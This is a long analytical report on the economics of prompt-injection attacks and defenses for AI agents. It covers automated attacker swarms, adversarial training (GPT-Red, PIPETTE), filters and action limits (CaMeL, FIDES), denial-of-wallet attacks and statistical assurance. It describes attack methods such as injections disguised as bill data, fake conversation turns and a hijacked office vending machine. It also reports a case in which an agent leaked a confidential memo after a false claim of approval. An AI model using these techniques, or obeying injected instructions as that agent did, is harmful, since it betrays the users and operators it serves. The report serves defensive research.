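| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
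| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the swarm, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 100% of the time, or 99.1% according to another table in the study. When Argon ran the swarm against itself, it broke 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 within 320. Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, open-weight models that anyone can download, resisted only 1% to 5% of the time at 150 attempts. They do well on standard tests of ability, so resistance evidently doesn't come with general capability. However, the study doesn't establish how much of Argon's resistance comes from hardening.

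The swarm also showed no sign of diminishing returns. If it had kept breaking Argon's remaining scenarios at the pace of its first 150 attempts, it would have broken about 26 by attempt 320, but it broke 34. In Chen and colleagues' search on GPT-5.5, by contrast, long searches added little. Sharing notes may explain the difference, although the teams also spent some of their early attempts on ready-made strategies.

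Learning from one scenario to the next helped the attacker even more. In a separate test, Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any ready-made strategies, and the target resisted in 35% of scenarios. When the swarm could save each new successful strategy and use it in later scenarios, resistance fell to 5%. An attacker who reuses successful strategies therefore pays much less per break than one who starts from scratch each time.

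Few outsiders could run the strongest version of this attack today. The researchers turned off the safety filters on the Gemini models doing the attacking, which ordinary customers can't do. When open-weight models ran the swarm instead, Argon resisted in 97% to 100% of scenarios at 150 attempts. So hardening keeps the attack difficult for those who lack a top model, but only until the models available to them become as good at attacking. The researchers also turned off Gemini's protections outside the model, so the figures describe the model alone, not the product a customer would use.

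### Training the attacker and the defender together

OpenAI has trained attackers on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a system in which an attacker and several defenders learn by playing against one another. In each round, a defender works on a realistic task, such as searching the web or editing code, until the system interrupts it and lets the attacker change one tool result or a few files. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. It earns a reward if the attack works and obeys the rules of the scenario, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.

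With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders that were weak in different ways forced it to look for each one's weaknesses. In a smaller experiment, training against a learning attacker made defenders more robust than training against a fixed one, and did so faster.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent commercial models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest published safety training run of its kind but don't give its cost in dollars. In a copy of a public competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human contestants had. After practicing on a simulation, it also hijacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

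OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To test whether the resistance would generalize, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on kinds of tasks they had left out of training. It resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. It improved especially on attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. When a user tried to override the developer's instructions this way, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

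When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, with no protections outside the model, its average success rate was below 4%. That figure is an average across attempts, not the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, so it can't be compared with SecPO's 8.8%.

Outsiders have found GPT-5.6 easier to break. The attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained in stages broke nearly half of its scenarios on GPT-5.6-Terra and almost all of them on GPT-5.6-Luna. The two teams used different scenarios and perhaps different versions of the model, so the results don't contradict each other. They suggest that a model can resist the attacker it trained against and still be vulnerable to one that uses different methods. Hardening had nonetheless made a successful attacker harder to train, since training directly against either Terra or Luna had failed.

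### Do cheap attacks make cheap training data?

If software can find thousands of working attacks for a few dollars each, a developer could collect them and train the model to resist them. SecPO and GPT-Red both support this idea. A company hardens a model once for all its users, so even $15,000 of training costs only 1.5 cents per person for a million users. A developer can also reuse a set of attacks for more than one model, as SecPO did.

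Training on more attacks does not always produce a stronger defense, however. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, ran two automated attackers on the same 560 practice scenarios and then hardened models on the attacks each had found. The attackers were PISmith, which Yin, Geng and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, and a similar system called RL-Hammer. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the scenarios and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. Yet hardening the model by reinforcement learning on PISmith's larger collection produced a weaker defense than hardening it on RL-Hammer's.

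The table shows how many of 40 test scenarios broke under the most successful of three new attacks. In imitation training, the model learns to copy the original model's responses to clean data. The last column comes from He and colleagues' own attacker, which earns an extra reward for finding a new kind of attack.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
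|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defense in three of the four comparisons, but the evidence is weak. Only the first difference, 19 against 11, is large, and with 40 scenarios even that could be chance. On Llama, PISmith's collection was only about 7% larger than RL-Hammer's, so those two rows are a poor test of whether a larger collection can produce a weaker defense. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the researchers chose the 40 scenarios because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results therefore cover known weak spots rather than typical tasks.

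He et al. suspect the cause is repetition. An attacker rewarded only for success gains little by looking for a second trick once it has found one that works. PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, which RL-Hammer could produce by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

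To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the technique behind each attack and grouped similar descriptions. They then used a model to score, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques in each attacker's collection accounted for a family of attacks that none of the attackers had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.2, PISmith's stopped improving early in the run, and PIPETTE's rose to about 0.6. No one has checked the scoring model's judgments against human ones, but the scores fit the results in the table, where PIPETTE's attacks gave the best defense every time. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. The number of distinct kinds of attack seems to matter more than the total number of attacks.

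Finding varied attacks costs more, since a language model has to generate and judge them and also analyze the successful ones. The training method can also make the agent worse at ordinary tasks. Imitation training appears to give the strongest defenses in the table, but with RL-Hammer's attacks it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 40.2% to 15.5%. Some of its apparent security may come from the agent giving up whenever the data looks odd. PIPETTE's training method avoids most of this loss by rewarding the individual words and actions that serve the user's task. With it, Llama completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks, and Qwen3-4B did slightly better than before.

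The complete PIPETTE system also held up against attackers that revised their injections over about 250 attempts. These attackers broke 0% to 10% of scenarios on the three models tested, but they ran on a small model with 4 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's results show how much a stronger attacker can change such figures.

Training data also gets more expensive as the model improves. SecPO's search rarely found an effective injection after step 30 of a training run of about 75 steps, even though it kept making 240 attempts per example. He and colleagues hardened each model only once, and they note that in a second round their attacker might succeed too rarely against the hardened model to learn from it. OpenAI addresses this by continuing to improve the attacker alongside the defender, which takes far more computing power than most developers can afford. A developer who relies on search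 alone pays as much as a criminal for each working attack, so if an attack on the hardened Qwen model costs seventy times as much as before, so does each new one for the next round of training.

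## What do protections around the model cost, and what do they stop?

A developer who can't retrain a model can still put other software around it. Filters are meant to stop injections from working, usually by scanning the text an agent reads and deleting anything that looks like an attack. Action limits restrict what a hijacked agent can do if an injection works anyway. They include withholding permissions, keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions, and asking a person to approve risky steps.

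The difference between filtering attacks and limiting an agent's actions matters most when attempts are nearly free. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed against an unprotected agent and a filter cuts that to 0.1%. The attacker now needs about 1,000 attempts on average instead of 10. At a third of a cent each, that costs about $3.30. But if the agent has no access to a bank account, no number of injection attempts can make it send money. Only an action limit can make further attempts useless, and only for the harm it rules out.

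### Filters against an adaptive attacker

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses with a search in which a language model revises known injections over six rounds. The attacker learns only how often each injection worked, not which defense the agent uses. The table shows eight of the defenses on GPT-4o-mini, an old and easily fooled model, in 389 AgentDojo scenarios.

| Defense | Type | Prewritten attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Tasks completed when not attacked |
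|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Progent | Action limit | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Action limit | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | Action limit | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Action limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

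PIGuard blocked every prewritten attack, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 28% of scenarios. PIGuard deletes sentences that look like instructions, so the search arrived at injections that looked like ordinary data. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the injection looked like part of the bill. The attack already succeeded in 26.0% of scenarios after two rounds of revision, and doubling the usual six rounds raised the rate only to 30.8%.

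Filters also delete text that the agent needs. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model. That loss is hard to justify for a model that already resists most injections. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the adaptive attack succeeded in 1.8% of scenarios with no defense and 0.8% with PIGuard, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 70.2% to 47.4%. A stronger attacker would succeed more often without the filter, but would presumably also get past the filter more often.

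The action limits held up better, though not equally well. Progent uses the user's request to decide which tool calls to allow, then enforces that list with fixed rules. DRIFT also plans from the request, but it uses a language model to check each action against the plan before the agent takes it. The adaptive attack more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT. Ma and colleagues found that their search generally did better against defenses that rely on a model's judgment while the agent is running, since an attacker can search for text that misleads that model too.

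### How CaMeL handles an email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), goes furthest in separating decisions from untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to the user's manager. In one of the emails, an attacker tells the agent to forward private messages to an outside address.

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarized, looks up the manager's address and sends the summary there.
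2. The program fetches the emails. The system labels their text as untrusted and stores it under a name, so that the program can pass the text along without the privileged model reading it.
3. A "quarantined" model, which can't call tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. The summary inherits the untrusted label because it came from untrusted text.
4. Before sending anything, ordinary code checks the action against a policy. Here the policy might require that the recipient's address come from the user or the company directory. It does, so the program sends the summary.

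The attacker's words reach only the quarantined model. Even if that model follows them completely, it can only return text. It can't add a recipient or send a second email, however the injection is worded.

Across five models, attacks on CaMeL succeeded in 0% to 1.8% of Ma and colleagues' scenarios. Adapting the attack raised the rate on only one model, from 0.3% to 0.5%, an increase of about one scenario. All the successes were in AgentDojo's travel tasks, and they may not be real hijackings. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) checked the travel results for similar designs by hand in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, and found that every apparent success against a policy-enforcing agent was harmless or wrongly scored.

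CaMeL still leaves several gaps. The attacker can corrupt the summary, for example by getting the quarantined model to leave it empty or write something false that the manager then acts on. Cases where an important detail has to come from untrusted text are harder. If the user says "pay this bill" and the account number is in the bill, the policy can block the payment, require checking with the user, or let whoever wrote the bill choose where the money goes.

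Wang and colleagues tested attacks of this sort on other defenses, including Progent. The injections changed a value the agent was copying, a condition it was checking or a calculation it was making. Progent did little better than no defense because the agent was still using a permitted tool.

Someone also has to write correct policies. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, because it would have needed extensive new policies for each domain. They cite an earlier study in which CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks. The design assumes that the tools are trustworthy, so it offers no protection against a malicious tool.

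### Lost work and human attention

CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, the five models completed an average of 73% of tasks without a defense and 37% with CaMeL. One reason is that many tasks require the agent to read something before it can decide what to do. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, nobody can write the plan before seeing the list.

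FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, is more flexible. It uses the same separation between a planner and a quarantined model, but the planner can also read untrusted text itself. From then on, the system treats the planner's decisions as untrusted too, and blocks risky actions or refers them to a person. The planner can instead send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether any email requests a meeting. An attacker who controls the answer might cause an unwanted meeting, but can't pass the planner new instructions.

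In Costa and colleagues' tests, 152 prewritten injections succeeded against a basic agent and none against FIDES. With the policy checks turned off, 21 succeeded, so hiding the text wasn't enough. The attacks weren't adaptive, so the zero successes against the full system are weaker evidence of its security than its design, in which no wording can change the outcome of a policy check.

The protected agent again completed far fewer tasks. With GPT-4o, the share completed fell from about 82% to 52%, averaged over 97 tasks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair because the protected agent has to finish without help, while the unprotected one acts freely, which no careful company would allow. In practice, many agents ask a person before doing anything consequential.

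With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. FIDES needed about 19 because it had to ask only when an action failed a policy check, and it completed a similar share of tasks. When no approvals were allowed, the ordinary agent completed 24% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Prudentia, a version of FIDES that takes the policies into account when it plans, completed 59%.

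Each approval request is also more useful when there are fewer of them. People who see constant requests start approving them without reading, which makes approval a weak filter, and an attacker can search for actions that look routine. Kolluri and colleagues instead assume in their tests that the person always catches an attack.

Asking people for fewer approvals takes more computation. With GPT-4o, a simple agent that tracked labels cost 0.4 to 1.1 cents per task, depending on the domain, while FIDES cost 1.5 to 3.3 cents and Prudentia 3.9 to 6.3. Over all 97 tasks, Prudentia would cost about $2.40 more than FIDES. In a test with a different model, o4-mini, Prudentia saved about 18 approvals. If the GPT-4o prices applied there, each approval avoided would cost about 14 cents, which someone earning $30 an hour makes in 16 seconds. So a large percentage increase in computing costs can be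 worthwhile if it saves someone's attention.

Wang and colleagues' survey shows how common each type of cost is among 41 published defenses.

| Cost | Defenses affected, of 41 | When the defender pays |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | 33 | For 18 of them, whenever an additional language model checks the agent's work |
| Compatibility | 19 | When rebuilding the agent (7), restructuring its prompts (8) or replacing its model (4) |
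| Lost function | 34 | Whenever a task depends on instructions or conditions the agent finds along the way |
| Human attention | 10 | When someone writes a policy or approves an action |

A defense can have low overhead because it refuses tasks. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, an agent with Progent took only 79% as long as an unprotected one, mainly because it refused many tasks early. It completed less than 30% of its tasks.

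The same defense can also reduce task completion much more in some jobs than in others. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Progent lowered task completion on AgentDojo by at most 7 percentage points for the three main models, but on AgentDyn it left two models completing less than 7% of tasks. ROPE, which blocks a sensitive action if a key detail came from untrusted text, preserved most of the agents' usefulness on both benchmarks. Some of the same researchers built ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

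### Making live attempts expensive

Defenders can also make each attempt take more time or effort. If an inbox has a rate limit of 20 messages a day per sender, 800 attempts from one account take 40 days. A ban forces the attacker to get a new account, and logs help the defender notice the attack and identify earlier messages that were part of it. For indirect injection, these controls have to apply to whoever supplies the text, because limiting how often customers can use an agent doesn't limit how many emails a stranger can send them.

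Suppose an attempt costs c in computing, a new account costs a, and the defender bans an account after n attempts on average. The cost per attempt is then

c + a / n

If computing costs a third of a cent per attempt and a $5 account allows ten attempts before it is banned, each attempt costs about 50 cents. A search that needs 800 attempts would then cost about $400, compared with less than $3 for computing alone.

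An attacker who can practice on a private copy avoids nearly all of this added cost. The 800 attempts on the copy cost less than $3, and the attacker pays the extra 50 cents only when trying the finished injection on the real target. If half of such injections work there, each success costs about $6. With these numbers, practicing on a copy is cheaper than searching on the live system as long as at least about 1 in 130 injections work on the real target.

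The evidence suggests many more than that do. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed their attacks on DRIFT and Progent using a cheap open model in place of GPT-4o, the model that helps run the defense. They then measured success with GPT-4o itself. The attacks on DRIFT still succeeded more than twice as often as the prewritten attack. This is only a partial test, because the agent itself stayed the same.

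Attacks also transferred from test setups to real targets in two cases. OpenAI's automated attacker practiced on a simulated vending machine before hijacking the real one, and the Cline intruder copied text that Khan had tested on a private copy of the project. These cases don't show how often attacks transfer in general, and failed transfers are less likely to make the news.

Rate limits and logs may reduce the damage even from an attacker who has practiced, by restricting how many people one injection can reach. Action limits remain just as effective when the attacker has a copy of the system. If CaMeL's policy is right, an attacker can study a perfect copy indefinitely without finding any wording that adds a recipient.

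### Running up the bill

Some attackers may only want to waste the defender's money. None of the 41 defenses that Wang and colleagues examined protects an agent's availability, meaning its ability to keep working at an acceptable cost. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which make an agent use far more paid computation than its task needs. Their attacker controls a tool that the agent already uses, which is harder to arrange than sending an email.

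The attack exploits the way agents remember their work. Each time the agent calls its model, it usually sends the whole conversation again, including old tool results, and pays for all of it. If the conversation starts with P tokens and every tool result adds T more, the total input over N calls is

N × P + (N(N − 1) / 2) × T

With P at 500 and T at 1,000, ten calls use 50,000 tokens and fifty calls use 1.25 million, which is 25 times as many. The malicious tool therefore returns long, plausible results that give the agent a reason to call it again.

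Zhang and colleagues could price 69 attack sessions, which had a median cost of 72 cents and a maximum of $3.40. The nine harmless sessions had a median cost of 1.4 cents and a maximum of 2.5 cents, but nine is a small baseline, and long legitimate tasks would cost more. Nobody would notice a loss of $3.40, but 10,000 sessions at the attacks' average cost would cost about $8,200.

Two other studies, both cited by Zhang and colleagues, measure the damage in tokens. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, malicious tools made agents produce up to 658 times as much text as normal. That figure counts output tokens, so the total bill wouldn't necessarily rise by the same factor. *Clawdrain* found a six- to sevenfold increase in token use in a realistic deployment of OpenClaw.

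A spending cap low enough to stop attacks can also stop legitimate work. With a fixed limit of 10 cents, an agent running on Mistral Small 4 finished only 13 of 24 legitimate tasks. When the software released more money only after verifying progress, the agent finished 22. With a cap, an attacker who only wants to stop the agent can also do so easily by using up the budget.

Shortening the agent's memory addresses the problem more directly. Keeping every tool result in full raised the average cost by 21% to 36% compared with deleting or condensing old results. With deletion, only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results succeeded on each of two models. When the software instead replaced old results with short lists of facts, 10 succeeded on one model and 11 on the other.

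Zhang and colleagues combined spending caps with limits on conversation length, growth and repeated tool calls. The combination stopped all 41 repeating attacks they tested, at strict, moderate and relaxed settings. However, the attacks were recordings of earlier sessions, so they couldn't adapt to the limits. A live attacker could try to stay just below each limit, although the spending cap would still limit the loss per session.

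## What does it cost to show that an agent is secure?

A company that has hardened its model and limited what its agent can do still has to decide whether to trust the agent with real work. For that it needs assurance, meaning evidence good enough to justify relying on the agent's security. Assurance is harder to get than a working attack, because one successful attack proves that the agent is vulnerable, while a tester whose attempts all fail has shown only that successful attacks are probably rare.

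### The rule of three

Suppose each attempt on a scenario succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. So if n attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, a result this clean would happen at most 5% of the time.

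For a scenario in which all 800 attempts by Chen and colleagues failed, the rule gives an upper limit on the success rate of 3/800, or about 1 in 270. At that rate, an attacker would need about 270 attempts on average, which cost less than a dollar with the researchers' cheapest software, so 800 failures don't rule out a one-dollar attack.

A stricter standard quickly becomes expensive to test. As an illustration, if each attempt costs 5 cents, an attacker with a 1 in 10,000 success rate needs 10,000 attempts on average to succeed, at a cost of $500. To rule out that success rate, a company needs 30,000 attempts that all fail, which cost $1,500. That is only three times what the attacker spends, but the company has to test every scenario, while the attacker needs only one that is weak. Testing 1,000 scenarios for each of 12 annual releases would cost the company $18 million a year.

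The cost also depends heavily on what the company wants to claim. The table uses the same prices and the same numbers of scenarios and releases.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failed attempts needed per scenario | Cost per scenario | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average success rate over all scenarios is below 1 in 10,000 | 30 | $1.50 | $18,000 |
| The rate in any given scenario is below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $1,500 | $18 million |
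| The rates in all 1,000 scenarios are below 1 in 10,000 | 99,000 | $4,950 | $59 million |
| In any given scenario, an attacker with $500 has less than a 5% chance | 584,000 | $29,200 | $350 million |

The first claim is cheap to show because the tester can pool attempts from every scenario, but the average can hide a scenario that is easier to break. If attacks on one scenario succeed 1% of the time, 30 attempts will all fail about 74% of the time, yet an attacker who finds that scenario can break it for about $5.

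The last row is closest to what most people mean by "secure". If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, an attacker who spends $500 has a 63% chance of getting through, so showing that the success rate is below 1 in 10,000 gives only weak assurance. To show that an attacker with k attempts has at most a small chance r of succeeding, a tester needs about 3k/r attempts, all of which fail. For r = 5%, that's 60 times as many attempts as the attacker makes.

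These prices also assume that no attack succeeds during the test. If the true success rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the company wants to show, attacks will still succeed at least once in 30,000 attempts in about a quarter of scenarios. The company then has to repair the agent and test the new version from the start. To pass at a reasonable price, an agent has to be far more secure than the company is trying to show.

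Cheaper search also lowers the tester's costs. At a third of a cent per attempt, roughly what Chen and colleagues' released software costs to run, the $18 million bill falls to a little over $1 million. The attacker's $500 falls by the same factor, so the ratio between the two sides' costs doesn't change.

### Why the bound is weaker than it looks

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent, but in adaptive attacks they aren't. If the 30,000 attempts consist of 30 techniques with 1,000 wordings each, and all the wordings of a technique succeed or fail together, the tester has made only 30 independent observations. The rule then gives a limit of 10% instead of 0.01%. Real searches fall somewhere between these extremes.

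Tests of AutoPI by Damianakis and Psounis show that extra attempts can add little. When AutoPI refined a single stock injection against Qwen3.6-35B, its successful attacks had used 20 different techniques by attempt 100, and the next 500 attempts per scenario added no new ones. Of the successful attacks, 99% kept a technique from the stock injection.

Dependence between attempts can also favor the attacker. If an attacker learns as it goes, like Google DeepMind's swarm, a long run of failures is weak evidence that later attempts will fail.

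A clean result also applies only to the attacks the tester ran. Chen and colleagues' hardened Qwen model resisted AgentDojo's stock injection in all 949 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the agent's work, the rule of three would put the share that this injection can break below about 0.3%. A stronger attack, the same researchers' genetic search, broke 8.8% of its scenarios.

### Counting the kinds of attack

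Testers can partly address this by reporting coverage, the number of distinct kinds of attack they tried or found to work. To count kinds, they need a list. Damianakis and Psounis use their own, called PIAtlas, which sorts injections by how the text is constructed rather than by how it reaches the agent or what the attacker wants. It has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. One class misrepresents where the text came from, another makes the text hard for filters to read, and a third gives the model reasons to comply.

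AutoPI's broad mode writes an injection for each sub-technique and then tries up to three variants of each one that fails. To compare it with other attackers, the researchers took each attacker's first successful injection in every scenario it broke. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the techniques in each injection three separate times, without seeing which attacker had written it, and the researchers counted a technique if at least two labelings included it. The table shows the results on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B.

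| Attacker | Scenarios broken at roughly equal cost | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, trying many techniques | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, refining one stock injection | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| *Climbing the Hill* attacker | 84.1% | 21 |

The *Climbing the Hill* attacker broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's broad mode but used ten fewer techniques. The comparison favors this attacker because its 21 techniques come from a longer run, in which it broke 87.4% of scenarios. More than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. A developer who tested only with this attacker would learn that the model is weak, but could block every technique it found and still leave at least ten working ones unblocked.

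Every technique on the list worked for at least one attacker, but six worked only for AutoPI and three only for its rivals. AutoPI had tried those three and failed, even though the other attackers' successes show that the model was vulnerable to them. An attacker's failure with a technique therefore does not prove that the model resists it.

AutoPI's advantage comes partly from how it was measured, because the same list guides its search and scores its results. Damianakis and Psounis checked for this by comparing random samples of 98 successes from each attacker. AutoPI's broad mode still averaged the most techniques, with 22.9, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for the *Climbing the Hill* attacker. When they measured how much the injections differed in meaning, without using the list, PIMiner matched AutoPI on one measure and beat it on another. The evidence that the *Climbing the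 Hill* attacker is narrow is stronger than the evidence that AutoPI is uniquely broad.

Another testing system, ASPIRE, showed a similar split between how often attacks succeed and how many distinct vulnerabilities they find. According to Damianakis and Psounis, a version that only refined promising attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a version that only explored new attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81.

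Missing the right technique can make an agent look much safer than it is. Let R_c be the share of scenarios that survive the best attacker restricted to class c. If a test tries only the classes in a set S, out of all the classes C, then

min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C

and the two are equal only if S includes a class as weak as the weakest one. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only one technique, which disguises the injection as a separate turn in the conversation, the model survived in only 36%. At least 24% of the scenarios had therefore passed the general test but broke under a single known technique within the same number of attempts. The general attacker was presumably free to use that technique as well, but didn't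 pursue it far enough.

Trying many techniques costs much less than bounding the success rate of any one of them. AutoPI can try every sub-technique once in about 133 attempts, or $6.65 per scenario at 5 cents each. But its broad mode makes at most four attempts per sub-technique in a scenario, and a technique that works half the time has about a 6% chance of failing all four. Making 30,000 attempts with each of the 132 sub-techniques would cost $198,000 per scenario.

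Even full coverage would include only the techniques listed in PIAtlas, which will grow as researchers catalog new ones. AutoPI also specifies only one sub-technique per injection, while the typical handwritten attack in the researchers' collection combines three techniques.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

To use the rule of three, the tester has to tell successful attacks from failed ones. The telltale-word test that Chen and colleagues audited gave false alarms on 67 of 1,024 outputs, or about 6.5%. At that rate, a test of 30,000 attempts would produce nearly 2,000 false alarms per scenario. Dismissing them at one minute each would take a person about 33 hours, which at $50 an hour would cost more than the $1,500 spent on the attempts.

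Chen and colleagues' stricter rule, which requires nine model calls to agree, made no errors on the same outputs. The rule of three applies to judges too, so this means an error rate below about 0.3%, which still allows nearly 90 false alarms in 30,000 attempts. The nine calls also add to the cost of each attempt. It might be cheaper to use the word test first and make the nine calls only when it finds something, since the word test missed no real successes in the sample.

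For assurance, missing a successful attack is worse than raising a false alarm. If a judge catches only half of the successful attacks, the tester needs twice as many clean attempts for the same bound. If it always misses one kind of attack, the bound is meaningless for that kind, however long the test runs. Strict voting increases the risk of misses. If each of nine calls detected a real success 95% of the time, independently, all nine would detect it only 63% of the time. Chen and colleagues found no such misses, but their sample can't rule out a low rate.

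Judging gets harder in real applications because an agent can claim to have done something it hasn't, or do something without mentioning it. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that evaluates automated security-testing tools rather than the agents they attack. It has 46 scenarios in ten open-source applications, including an email assistant, a trading agent and an online shop. Each scenario has its own checker, a program that relies on the application's logs and stored data rather than the testing tool's verdict. In one shop scenario, for instance, the checker looks for actual customer data in outgoing email.

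Zhou and colleagues have published only two case studies so far, both using a testing tool called Promptfoo. In one, the tool posed as an ordinary member of a company group chat and tried to get a confidential memo from an agent named Morty. Morty refused the first three requests. The fourth message claimed that a manager had approved the request, and Morty accepted this. After the fifth, Morty got the memo's contents from another agent and posted them to the group. The checker confirmed the leak by matching all three protected details. A test limited to three messages would have found no leak.

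In the other case, the tool used all ten of its messages trying to get a password-like key from a coding agent. The agent refused, but it did run a harmless login test, and the tool used the result to justify its next request. The checker found no leaked key. As Zhou and colleagues point out, such a result shows only that this tool failed at this attack under these conditions, not that the agent is secure.

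A tester also has to separate attacks the agent resisted from tests that didn't work. If an injection never reaches the agent or the application crashes, the run doesn't test the agent's resistance. GreyZone records such runs separately, but AutoPI counts an attempt lost to a connection error toward its attempt limit. If a fifth of 30,000 attempts were lost this way, the remaining 24,000 would support an upper bound of only 1 in 8,000 on the attack success rate.

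Zhou and colleagues give no dollar costs, but their method clearly takes engineering work. They had to replace outside services with controlled versions, such as an imitation of Gmail and a simulated stock-trading account. An attack can change stored data and affect the next run, so each scenario needs a way to restore its starting state. If a reset took 30 seconds, resetting after each of 30,000 attempts would take 250 hours of machine time. A checker detects only the violation it was written for, so an agent that resists the planned theft but leaks something else can still pass.

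### Making the bill smaller

Companies can save money by retesting only what has changed. If each release after the first affects a tenth of the scenarios, the $18 million bill falls to about $3.2 million. This is reasonable when the change is a new tool that few tasks use, but much riskier when the model itself changes, because training can have effects in unexpected places. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which training the model to recognize injections in tool results left early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user had pasted.

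Sharing attack sets saves testers the cost of searching for attacks. Damianakis and Psounis collected one working injection for each of 670 AgentDojo scenarios and replayed them against three action-limiting defenses. At 5 cents a run, replaying the whole set once costs about $34. On the 351 scenarios that all three defenses supported, 7.7% of the injections still worked against Progent, 2.6% against DRIFT and 8.3% against ROPE. Replaying attacks is a cheap way to find weaknesses, but these rates are lower bounds because the attacks didn't adapt to the defenses. Anthropic warns in its system card that such fixed sets "can provide a false sense of security". Developers can also train on a public set, and blocking every attack in it is then little evidence that a system will block new ones. Sharing scenarios and checkers, as Zhou and colleagues do, avoids part of this problem because each tester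 can bring a different attacker.

A company needs less evidence if it limits attempts on the live agent. If monitoring stops an attacker after 30 attempts, showing that the attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding takes about 1,800 test attempts that all fail, which cost $90 per scenario instead of $29,200. The saving disappears if attackers can practice on a private copy of the agent.

Replacing sampling with a guarantee from the agent's design saves the most. With CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions, a tester can check the policy and the code that enforces it instead of trying thousands of attack wordings. The check still takes skilled work, and a mistake in the policy would invalidate the guarantee, but the cost doesn't rise with the number of attempts an attacker might make.

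If a design like this ruled out the harm in 900 of the 1,000 scenarios, the company would need to sample only the other 100, for $1.8 million a year. Those 100 scenarios would probably include the hardest cases, such as paying a bill that a stranger wrote.

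## When does a cheap attack become a profitable one?

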